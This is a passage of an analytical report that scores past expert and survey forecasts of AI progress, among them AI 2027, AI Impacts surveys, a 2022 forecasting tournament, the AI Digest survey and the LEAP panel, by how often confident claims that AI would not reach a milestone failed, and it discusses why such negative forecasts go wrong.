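*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is probably the best-known fast forecast. In it, AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario by comparing the actual pace of progress on each measure with the predicted pace. In February 2026, progress on the quantitative measures was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. A note added in July, after more data had come in, revised this to about 75%.

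At 75% of the scenario's pace, a year of it takes 16 months. Its dates were therefore too early as predictions, but many would have worked well as "no earlier than" dates of the kind Brooks uses. For example, the scenario had AI scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and the best actual score was 74.5%. A claim that AI would not score above 85% by then would have been right, which matters more to a planner than whether 85% was a good guess.

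Even if progress averages less than 100% of the scenario's pace, some developments can still arrive sooner than it predicted. The scenario put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $18 billion, but it reached about $20 billion. The gap has since grown. Todd notes that the scenario predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on coding horizons had been 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of their model, so that curve narrowly failed as an upper bound. The graph they first published contained an error that made the curve rise faster. Progress had been only 0.66 times as fast as that curve, so the mistaken curve was the better upper bound.

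The most serious miss came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from those estimates that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this at less than 4%. If that forecast is treated as an impossibility claim made with 96% confidence, its Brier score is about 0.92.

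The fastest well-known forecast probably underestimated how much AI speeds up AI research, but this is not certain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This speed-up is one of the quantities a government would most like to bound.

### Taking company leaders at their word

Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026, AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only a little. Someone who had assumed that what they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. This suggests treating the date a leader gives as the earliest possible.

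Todd offers this as a rule of thumb and gives no list of graded statements. The rule leaves no margin at its lower end, because if some promises come true in six months, a bound of seven months will sometimes fail. How well it works also depends on which leaders and which technology it is applied to. The 18 driverless-car dates that Brooks checked would all have held as bounds, but a city that prepared for driverless traffic on the executives' schedule would have been years too early.

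ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, describes a fast scenario that fits Todd's rule better. He had seen reasonable arguments that AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by about August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, managed between two and four hours, depending on the set of tasks. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They write in a footnote that if nobody at the AI companies thought this could happen by 2029, that would be a pretty good reason to think it won't. Agreement among company staff would matter because they are the people most inclined to expect a breakthrough and best placed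 to see it coming.

But some researchers at the companies expect automated coders soon, so the footnote gives no bound for that capability. It is useful only where even the optimists expect slow progress.

One way around this is to ask a forecaster who expects fast progress for a date that is probably too early. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive before January 2027. That amounts to an impossibility claim at 90% confidence from someone with good reason to be cautious about making one. The forecast assumes that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would make the claim more likely to hold.

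### When the line bends

An exponential trend can speed up, and forecasts based on the old rate then soon become much too low. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches about 270 hours after a year. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor, from 10 to 100, so the horizon reaches 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

This is a live possibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic as finding that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR's assessors saw no bottleneck that would stop it going faster still. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

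Keeping deadlines short is the best way to handle the possibility of faster progress. Over three months, halving the doubling time raises the bound only from 48 hours to 86, so a planner who allows for the faster rate still gets a usable number. The planner then has to recalculate every few months, because forecasts can change quickly. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 in January 2026 to mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August.

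Trends can also slow down. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* disputes that METR's data show exponential growth. Using 228 tasks and 26 AIs, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Horizons rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so much of the growth visible in March 2025 was within this easy range. That was a good reason to expect slower growth afterwards, but growth didn't slow. If it does, an upper bound based on the trend will be higher than necessary but still correct.

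### Tests that run out and feats with no trend

A measured trend needs tasks that the best models still fail. In early 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described its newly expanded task set as "now nearly saturated". The set had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's practice of leaving models with horizons above 16 hours out of the fitted trend.

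Saturation is a particular problem for upper bounds, because a false claim can go unrefuted when the test has too few hard tasks. If a test contains hardly any tasks longer than 20 hours, nobody can use it to show that AI has passed 100 hours.

METR's remedy is to build longer tasks, as it did for the November update, but Cotra doubts that this can go on indefinitely. A team can split a month's work into parts, which it can't do with debugging a failing test. Many month-long projects may therefore be a series of shorter tasks, and an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any size by splitting them up and delegating the parts. She thinks this probably won't fully work, but to the extent that it does, a limit of "no more than 200 hours" would no longer rule anything out.

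Many important feats have no trend line. Todd could follow scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. He forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, and AI reached 94% by September. But no such score existed for problems that nobody had solved. He thought these might be much harder for AI than FrontierMath, and gave it a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by December 2027. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, 15 months before that deadline, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd's error was in judging how progress on the test would carry over to unsolved problems, and a trend line can't remove the need for that judgment.

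The same step is also a problem in forecasts of automated coding. Lifland and colleagues say it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one year after seeing what Opus 4.6 could do.

They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers. In their simplest version, the speed-up is 2 times today and an automated coder corresponds to 20 times. The excess over 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of May 2028. The required level is less uncertain with this measure, but Kokotajlo still had to choose all three numbers partly by judgement, drawing on surveys of AI company staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

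Work that depends on taste or judgement is even harder to forecast from a trend. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When every result is zero, there is no trend to extend. A forecaster has to rely on a sense of what is hard or assume that AI could do the task any day.

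### Bounds too loose to use

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the trend lines are much too high for real work. He compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their staff had given to AI. To extend METR's line to newer models, he used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. At 80% success, his horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. The *AI 2027* figures were more than 100 times as long.

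His method gives 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's figure means that AI could be trusted at that success rate with jobs of about 12 minutes.

Some of this gap probably comes from his method. His 26.7 hours is for 80% success, while METR's measured maximum of 27 hours in November is for 50%. The 80% horizon should be well below that. Naam also mentions the objection that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If one task in five can't be done by anyone as described, no AI will reach 80% at any length. But even a tenfold gap would matter, and other evidence points the same way. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

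Loose bounds can lead to bad decisions. A company that accepts 270 hours as next year's limit can't rule out AI doing any task that takes a person less than about seven working weeks, which includes nearly everything its staff do. If it stops hiring on that basis and Naam is right, it will be badly understaffed.

A regulator worried about misuse has more reason to use the high figure. Cotra notes that in early 2026 AI agents already seemed to manage more than 100 hours' worth of work on some very precisely specified tasks, such as writing a C compiler. An attacker can look for a task like that, have an agent attempt it many times, and keep an attempt that works.

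## How surveys and tournaments have scored

The experts covered so far were mostly a few people giving their answers on a stage, in a blog or over a bet. Since 2016, researchers have also asked thousands of people questions about AI tied to specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to score the answers.

Hardly any of these questions asked what AI will not do. But a forecaster who gives AI a 2% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025 has in effect claimed, with 98% confidence, that it won't. A late predicted date is a weaker claim, because someone whose 50% date for a milestone is 2050 gives it a 50% chance of coming sooner. One early arrival therefore doesn't prove them wrong. How early the milestone came matters more, as does whether a group's surprises were nearly all in the same direction.

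### Four surveys of AI researchers

The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts sends to people who publish at leading AI conferences. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the latest round, held in 2024.

In a 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked each researcher about four of 39 tasks. Half the researchers gave the years by which they thought a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible by certain years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For each task, the team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves of about 250 people.

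A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, even if no lab wants to. This definition includes tasks that go undone only because nobody tries, but it also means that nobody can observe the exact date a task becomes feasible. A success gives only an upper bound on that date. If a lab's AI did a task in September 2026, the task was feasible by September 2025 at the latest.

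The 2016 respondents forecast language tasks fairly well. They expected AI to translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2024 and to write a good high-school history essay by 2026, and GPT-4 could do both in 2023. Their forecast was much less accurate for the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, where they expected AI to match the best entrants in about 2050. In November 2025, about 25 years before that date, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student got 90.

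The surveyed experts were too early on at least one physical task. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee by about 2022, but no robot could by then.

In the later surveys, researchers became more cautious about many tasks. Grace and colleagues found that the expected dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later since the 2016 survey. Although ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and they moved later for 11 of 32 tasks. Some of the 2023 answers still look reasonable. Researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model, and AI agents can now do both.

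The biggest miss was on unsolved mathematics. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the 2023 respondents expected AI to need 27 years (until 2050) to solve a long-standing open problem and 22 years to start routinely proving theorems fit for top journals. Todd reports that by December 2024 the expected date for a long-standing problem had moved later, to about 2054. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, 21 months after that survey and about 28 years before the expected date.

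The 2023 question asks for a solution "without more input from humans" to any long-standing problem from a suitable list, which need not be a Millennium Prize problem. AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October, and it would be very surprising if people had made an essential contribution to all of them. The Riemann proof doesn't qualify, because Alpöge steered the search. Navier–Stokes is a better candidate, though a strict judge would want to know how much OpenAI's staff contributed.

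The 2054 date allows only a rough estimate of the researchers' confidence about 2026, if they thought the problem had the same chance of being solved each year until it was solved. A 50% chance over 30 years then implies a 4% chance over 21 months. The assumption seems to suit these respondents. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, which on the same assumption implies an 11% chance by 2027, close to the 10% they actually gave. The 2024 survey therefore amounted to an impossibility claim at about 96% confidence, and its Brier score is about 0.92.

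The researchers also got the order of events wrong. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematics problem. That gap has either vanished or reversed, depending on whether AI can already write a bestseller.

### How the question changes the answer

Grace and colleagues tested how much question wording changed forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task. Researchers asked to name a year for each probability gave a 50% chance of this happening within 17 years, while those asked to name a probability for each year gave a 50% chance within 34 years.

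This is a problem for anyone collecting impossibility claims, because "What is the chance that AI will do this by 2028?" is the type of question that produces later dates. An organiser could ask the same expert both types of question and use whichever answer gives the earlier date to set an upper bound.

Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" made an even bigger difference. The 50% date for machines doing every occupation better and more cheaply than people was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. Yudkowsky had complained about the same gap in the 2016 survey. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, at most one of those dates can be a good guide to what AI will be able to do.

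The respondents had also spent little time on these questions. They typically took 16 minutes to complete the survey, for $50 or an equivalent reward, and only 7.6% said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when machines would reach this level. The surveys show what AI researchers believe when asked, which is what a planner would get from consulting one informally, but they are weaker evidence of what the same researchers could produce with a day's work.

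### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave people more time and more reason to think. In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 forecasting questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, also from the institute, scores the first 38 questions to resolve.

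The table gives the probability each group assigned to four AI outcomes that happened. MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
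| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad question is the closest to an impossibility claim. The superforecasters were 97.7% confident that AI would not reach gold level by 2025, but it did in July 2025. Their Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, both very poor. The difference could still have mattered, because a planner who ignores anything with less than a 5% chance would have prepared for the gold medal based on the experts' forecast but not the superforecasters'.

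The figures for the other three outcomes presumably give the chance of a score at least as high as the one AI reached. Over the long run, a well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50% on such questions. Both groups averaged far below that, but there were only four questions, and they are hardly independent. Language models improved much faster after 2022 than people expected, which could explain all four misses.

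The same forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost much less by 2024 than it did. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. They also greatly overestimated progress in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. So a planner can't correct these forecasts by assuming that every new technology will arrive sooner than experts think.

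Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and both did much better than educated members of the public. The superforecasters' skill at other subjects evidently did not carry over to AI.

### Why a no-change forecast beat people

Individual forecasters in the tournament also scored worse than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

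An algorithm that assumed no change correctly forecast carbon removal. Machines were capturing about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2022, and they captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount. Many of the other questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A person who gives such an event a 5% chance receives a small Brier penalty each time it doesn't happen, even if 5% is the correct probability, while an algorithm that assumes no change receives no penalty until the event happens.

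That finding should make a planner wary of any single forecaster's reasons for expecting change, but it does not make "no change" a safe upper bound for AI. No AI had reached gold level at the Olympiad by 2022, so the no-change algorithm would have given that result a probability of zero, and its log score would have been infinite when an AI later achieved it.

The median of people's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm. It did not beat the trend, which supports the case for trend lines, although the comparison covered all the subjects in the tournament and not just AI.

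### The 2025 AI Digest survey

A survey for the website AI Digest allows the no-change forecast to be tested on AI alone. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report that it ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and kept the answers of 421 people. They forecast the best scores that AI would achieve on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared their medians with the results:

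| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the survey's median forecasts were off by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change would have been off by 40. Some respondents answered after OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model, while the survey was open. A no-change forecast that started from o3's scores on the two benchmarks where it set a record would still have been off by 30 points on average.

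This is the best result in any of these exercises, and it covered a year when AI improved very quickly. People can forecast next year's benchmark scores fairly well if somebody shows them the current scores and asks for a number.

AI exceeded four of the five median forecasts. If the medians were well calibrated and the questions independent, AI would exceed at least four about 19% of the time by chance, so this is little evidence of bias. But a median is not an upper bound, and a planner who had treated 62% as the limit on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, would have underestimated AI's score by 20 points. Cybersecurity is one of the areas where a regulator would most want a bound to hold.

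The respondents weren't typical experts. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. About three quarters reported some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Their accuracy doesn't seem to come only from expecting fast progress, since those who gave later dates for human-level machines were slightly more accurate, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

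Their forecasts of what AI would do outside benchmarks were less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

### Biological risk

The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise the danger ratings it gives its own models in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. In April it dropped persuasion, another of the four areas, from its framework, so that question never resolved. Question writers warn about this kind of specification problem.

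The fourth area covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Respondents gave a 30% chance that the rating would rise from "medium" to "high". It did, so their Brier score was 0.49. Epoch AI found that many of them had focused on whether AI could invent a new threat, which it apparently couldn't. But the rating would also rise if AI could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known threat, and they did not expect that.

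In another 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 superforecasters, when AI would match a top team of virologists at solving practical laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected this around 2030 or later. By the time the study came out in July, tests had shown that o3, which OpenAI released in April, could already do it.

This error of about five years may be more serious than the 28-year error in mathematics, because the experts thought that AI with this ability would make a man-made epidemic several times more likely. A government that accepted their date would have postponed its precautions until the end of the decade, even though it needed them that spring.

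The test measures troubleshooting on written questions, and someone who gets good answers from an AI may still fail at the laboratory bench. The result refutes a claim about what AI would know by 2030, but it is much weaker evidence of how many people can now make a virus.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly sends new questions to AI scientists, industry staff, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and a sample of the public. LEAP could become the best record of expert forecasts about AI because it can repeat questions and score the same people for years. Most of its questions are about 2030 and 2040, but a few have already resolved or nearly resolved.

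The LEAP panel's forecasts for FrontierMath were much too low. Most were below Todd's 32% for the end of 2026, but AI scored about 40% a year before then and later reached 94%. AI Digest's respondents were more accurate, forecasting 40% for the end of 2025. Most LEAP members forecast less than that for the end of 2026, even though they answered more than six months after the AI Digest survey closed.

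Experts also underestimated progress on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a survey, run from 20 November to 20 December 2025, in which the median expert forecast a best score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within a few weeks. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025.

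This miss is less dramatic than it looks. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The previous best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each additional correct answer adds almost seven points, so forecasting the score to within ten points takes some luck. Even so, the experts' 14% forecast amounted to only about two problems for the whole of the following year.

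The panel had a clear trend to follow when forecasting METR's time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that AI's 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

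The experts' median implied a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months, a doubling time of about seven months, in line with METR's older trend. The faster trend since 2024, which doubled about every four months, would have given 6.4 hours. Todd forecast six hours and wrote in October that this seemed on track, so the experts' median was probably too low by almost half. The experts may not have calculated a doubling time, but they would have done better using the faster published trend.

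### Millennium Prize problems

The panel's question about the Millennium Prize problems is the most useful for scoring impossibility claims because it includes a probability, a deadline and a condition on human help. The experts put the chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially assist in solving one, at 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert put it at 60% by 2040.

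By the end of November 2026, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis. AI plainly gave substantial assistance with the second problem, which is all the question required, though people can argue about whether AI solved it.

The experts had therefore made an impossibility claim at 90% confidence more than two years before its deadline, and it failed with more than a year left. Its Brier score is 0.81. The organisers may take longer to resolve the question officially if they wait for the Clay Mathematics Institute to award a prize, but that delay would only be administrative.

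One failure at 90% confidence is not strong evidence that the panel forecasts poorly, and some of its experts came much closer than the median. A quarter of them gave the event at least a 50% chance of happening by 2030, while another quarter gave it 10% or less. A planner who looked only at the median would have missed the higher forecasts. According to the panel's white paper, disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in forecasts across all its questions, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

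The panel also underestimated commercial success. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. The panel's forecast for AI use at work was closer. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%.

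### The disputed scenario question

*Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, said that of the institute's three scenarios for 2030, the average expert gave the "rapid" one a 23% chance and the "slow" one 28%. This is one of the panel's best-known results, but the figures were not the probabilities they appeared to be. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. In the slow one, it is a useful assistant but does not transform anything.

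A reader objected that the institute had misreported the survey's answers. The survey had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. The institute then reworded the result to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The two statements can mean very different things. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of her colleagues, the enthusiasts, to call it rapid. She answers 23%, although she gives the rapid scenario no chance. Another expert thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that no one will. His average expectation is also 23%. Nobody can turn the combined figure into an impossibility claim without knowing which kind of expert gave it.

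The reader also complained that respondents had to choose among three scenarios and that even the slow one included considerable progress, a problem that rewording couldn't fix. Anyone who expected less progress had no suitable option, and people who see three choices tend to give each some weight.

The 2026 survey handled a similar question better. It still used the panel as the judge, but asked for the probability that more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists by a given year. That question has a yes-or-no outcome, so the answer is a real probability that anyone can score.

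### Forecasts that erred the other way, and claims still open

In 2021, the OECD's experts thought AI could already answer most of the reading questions in the Survey of Adult Skills, and most of them expected it to manage the entire reading and mathematics tests by 2026. That forecast was almost certainly right, because AI can now solve far harder problems, though a strict scorer would want to see a current model take the actual tests. It was also an easier forecast than most of those above, since AI had already made much of the progress needed.

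The record should also include forecasts that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment. These have been correct so far, but they get less attention because there was no large change.

Some confident claims have yet to resolve. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%. In late 2025, the median expert, superforecaster and member of the public on the LEAP panel all gave a 5% chance that by the end of 2027 there would be three companies that were each worth at least $10 billion and had five or fewer full-time employees. That forecast is an impossibility claim at 95% confidence.

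The table compares the main forecasts with what happened. For probabilities, it gives the size of the miss as a Brier score, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

| Exercise | Forecast | Outcome | Size of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | AI matches the best Putnam entrants: about 2050 | 2025 | 25 years too late |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee: about 2022 | Not done by then | Too early |
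| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI solves a long-standing mathematics problem: about 2050 | September 2026 | About 24 years too late |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | The same: about 2054 | September 2026 | About 28 years too late |
| OECD, 2021 | AI can do all the adult reading and mathematics questions: by 2026 | Almost certainly true | None |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Olympiad gold by 2025: 2.3% | July 2025 | 0.95 |
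| 2022 tournament, experts | Olympiad gold by 2025: 8.6% | July 2025 | 0.84 |
| AI Digest, 2025 | SWE-Bench Verified: 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| AI Digest, 2025 | Cybench: 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| AI Digest, 2025 | FrontierMath: 40% | 40.7% | Under 1 point too low |
| AI Digest, 2025 | OpenAI raises its weapons-risk rating to "high": 30% | It did | 0.49 |
| Biosecurity study, 2025 | AI matches top virologists at troubleshooting: around 2030 or later | April 2025 | At least about 5 years too late |
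| LEAP, 2025 | FrontierMath at the end of 2026: mostly below 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Mostly more than 60 points too low |
| LEAP, 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) in 2026: 14% | At least 33% | At least 19 points too low |
| LEAP, 2025 | AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027: 10% | September 2026 | 0.81 |
| LEAP, 2026 | METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026: 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May, probably about 6 by December | Probably too low by almost half |

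## Why experts' negative forecasts fail

Some causes of a bad forecast are easy to fix, though others may have no fix. For example, an expert who misjudges next year's AI because she last used a chatbot in 2023 could spend an afternoon using a new one. Most of the forecasters may also have reasoned well, and AI improved faster than anyone had reason to expect. In that case, better questions would not have helped much.

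### Hard for people, hard for machines

People tend to judge how hard a task will be for AI by how hard it is for them. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), for example, reported that its maths problems typically take specialists hours or days, and that no model tested could solve more than 2% of them. The Fields Medallist Terence Tao reviewed some of the research-level problems and expected that AI would be unable to solve the hardest for at least several years. Timothy Gowers, a fellow medallist, said they looked like things he "had no idea how to solve".

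Six weeks later OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of the benchmark. Those were probably the easier problems, so Tao's expectation could still have proved correct. But AI reached 94% in September 2026, 22 months after he stated it. "Several years" is vague, but it must mean more than two, so his expectation was wrong.

Problems are often hard for people because few know the relevant mathematics. In interviews that Epoch AI published around the same time, Tao mentioned research areas where only about a dozen papers contain the relevant ideas. A newcomer may need years to catch up, while a model may already have been trained on those papers. Gowers made nearly the same point when he suggested that AI could apply techniques that are fundamentally routine but not routine for most people, who lack the expertise. His own difficulty with the problems was therefore a poor guide to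 how AI would do.

The same habit makes forecasters too optimistic about tasks people find easy, such as folding laundry. It also seems to have affected the forecasts for Cybench, where AI beat AI Digest's median forecast by 20 points. Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' reasons and found people citing how hard the benchmark looked instead of extending its trend.

An organiser can avoid much of this by showing experts the past scores and asking them to forecast the next one. AI Digest's survey opened three weeks after FrontierMath's launch, and its median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. Probably few of its respondents knew as much mathematics as Tao, but they had an easier question, and some had already seen o3's score. For a feat that has no score, such as proving a famous conjecture, experts still have to judge by how hard it seems.

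### Ruling out every route

An expert who doesn't know how to get AI to do a task can easily conclude that nobody will find a way. The 2017 panellist who ruled out a high score on Winograd schemas "regardless of the techniques people use" was making a claim about every method anyone might try.

Suppose ten research teams are each trying a different approach, and each approach has a 5% chance of succeeding by the deadline. An expert who gives each approach a 95% chance of failing is perfectly calibrated. But if the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance is much closer to 5% if they would all succeed or fail for the same reason, such as the amount of computing power available.

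People often underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a bet that paid out if they drew at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which 10% of the marbles were red, putting the marble back each time. The bet had a 52% chance of winning, but most people preferred a simple bet with a 50% chance.

Epoch AI's interviews with mathematicians show how experts can miss a route around an obstacle. The mathematicians identified real obstacles for AI, including that published papers leave out failed attempts, so models never learn from them. They suggested some ways round this, such as recording mathematicians at work with AI and using proof checkers to generate practice material. Epoch AI added one that none of them had mentioned, using reinforcement learning to improve a model's chains of reasoning.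 OpenAI's o1 already worked this way. Todd counts reinforcement learning among the four main drivers of progress since then.

Tao also said in his interview that he did not see AI doing mathematical research unassisted within three or four years, because people would first need a lot of experience working with it. He was assuming that full automation would come through this kind of collaboration. His claim is still open, though the Navier–Stokes solution may count against it, depending on how much OpenAI's staff contributed.

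Organisers can ask experts to list the routes and give each a probability, with an extra entry for methods nobody has thought of. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) describes a related approach, in which a website made forecasters give a probability to every possible outcome because earlier research had found that this improves calibration. If the list is long, an expert who gives every far-fetched route 2% will end up with a total that is much too high, and the probability for unknown methods is still a guess.

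### Misreading growth

Todd describes two mistakes in his own forecasts that probably affected other people's too. One was splitting the difference between a slow trend and a fast one. For METR's time horizon, he forecast 12 hours, between the slow trend's 7 hours and the fast trend's 32.

Neither trend leads to 12 hours. A forecaster who gives each trend a 50% chance of continuing and offers 12 hours as an upper bound has a 50% chance of being wrong.

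Todd's other mistake was about small percentages. A rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark looks like the same amount of progress as a rise from 10% to 12%. He now treats it as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, because the score doubles in both cases. Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, so it is safer to work with odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds. If that took six months, the two ways of extending the trend soon diverge:

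| Method | Now | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two points every six months | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 12% |
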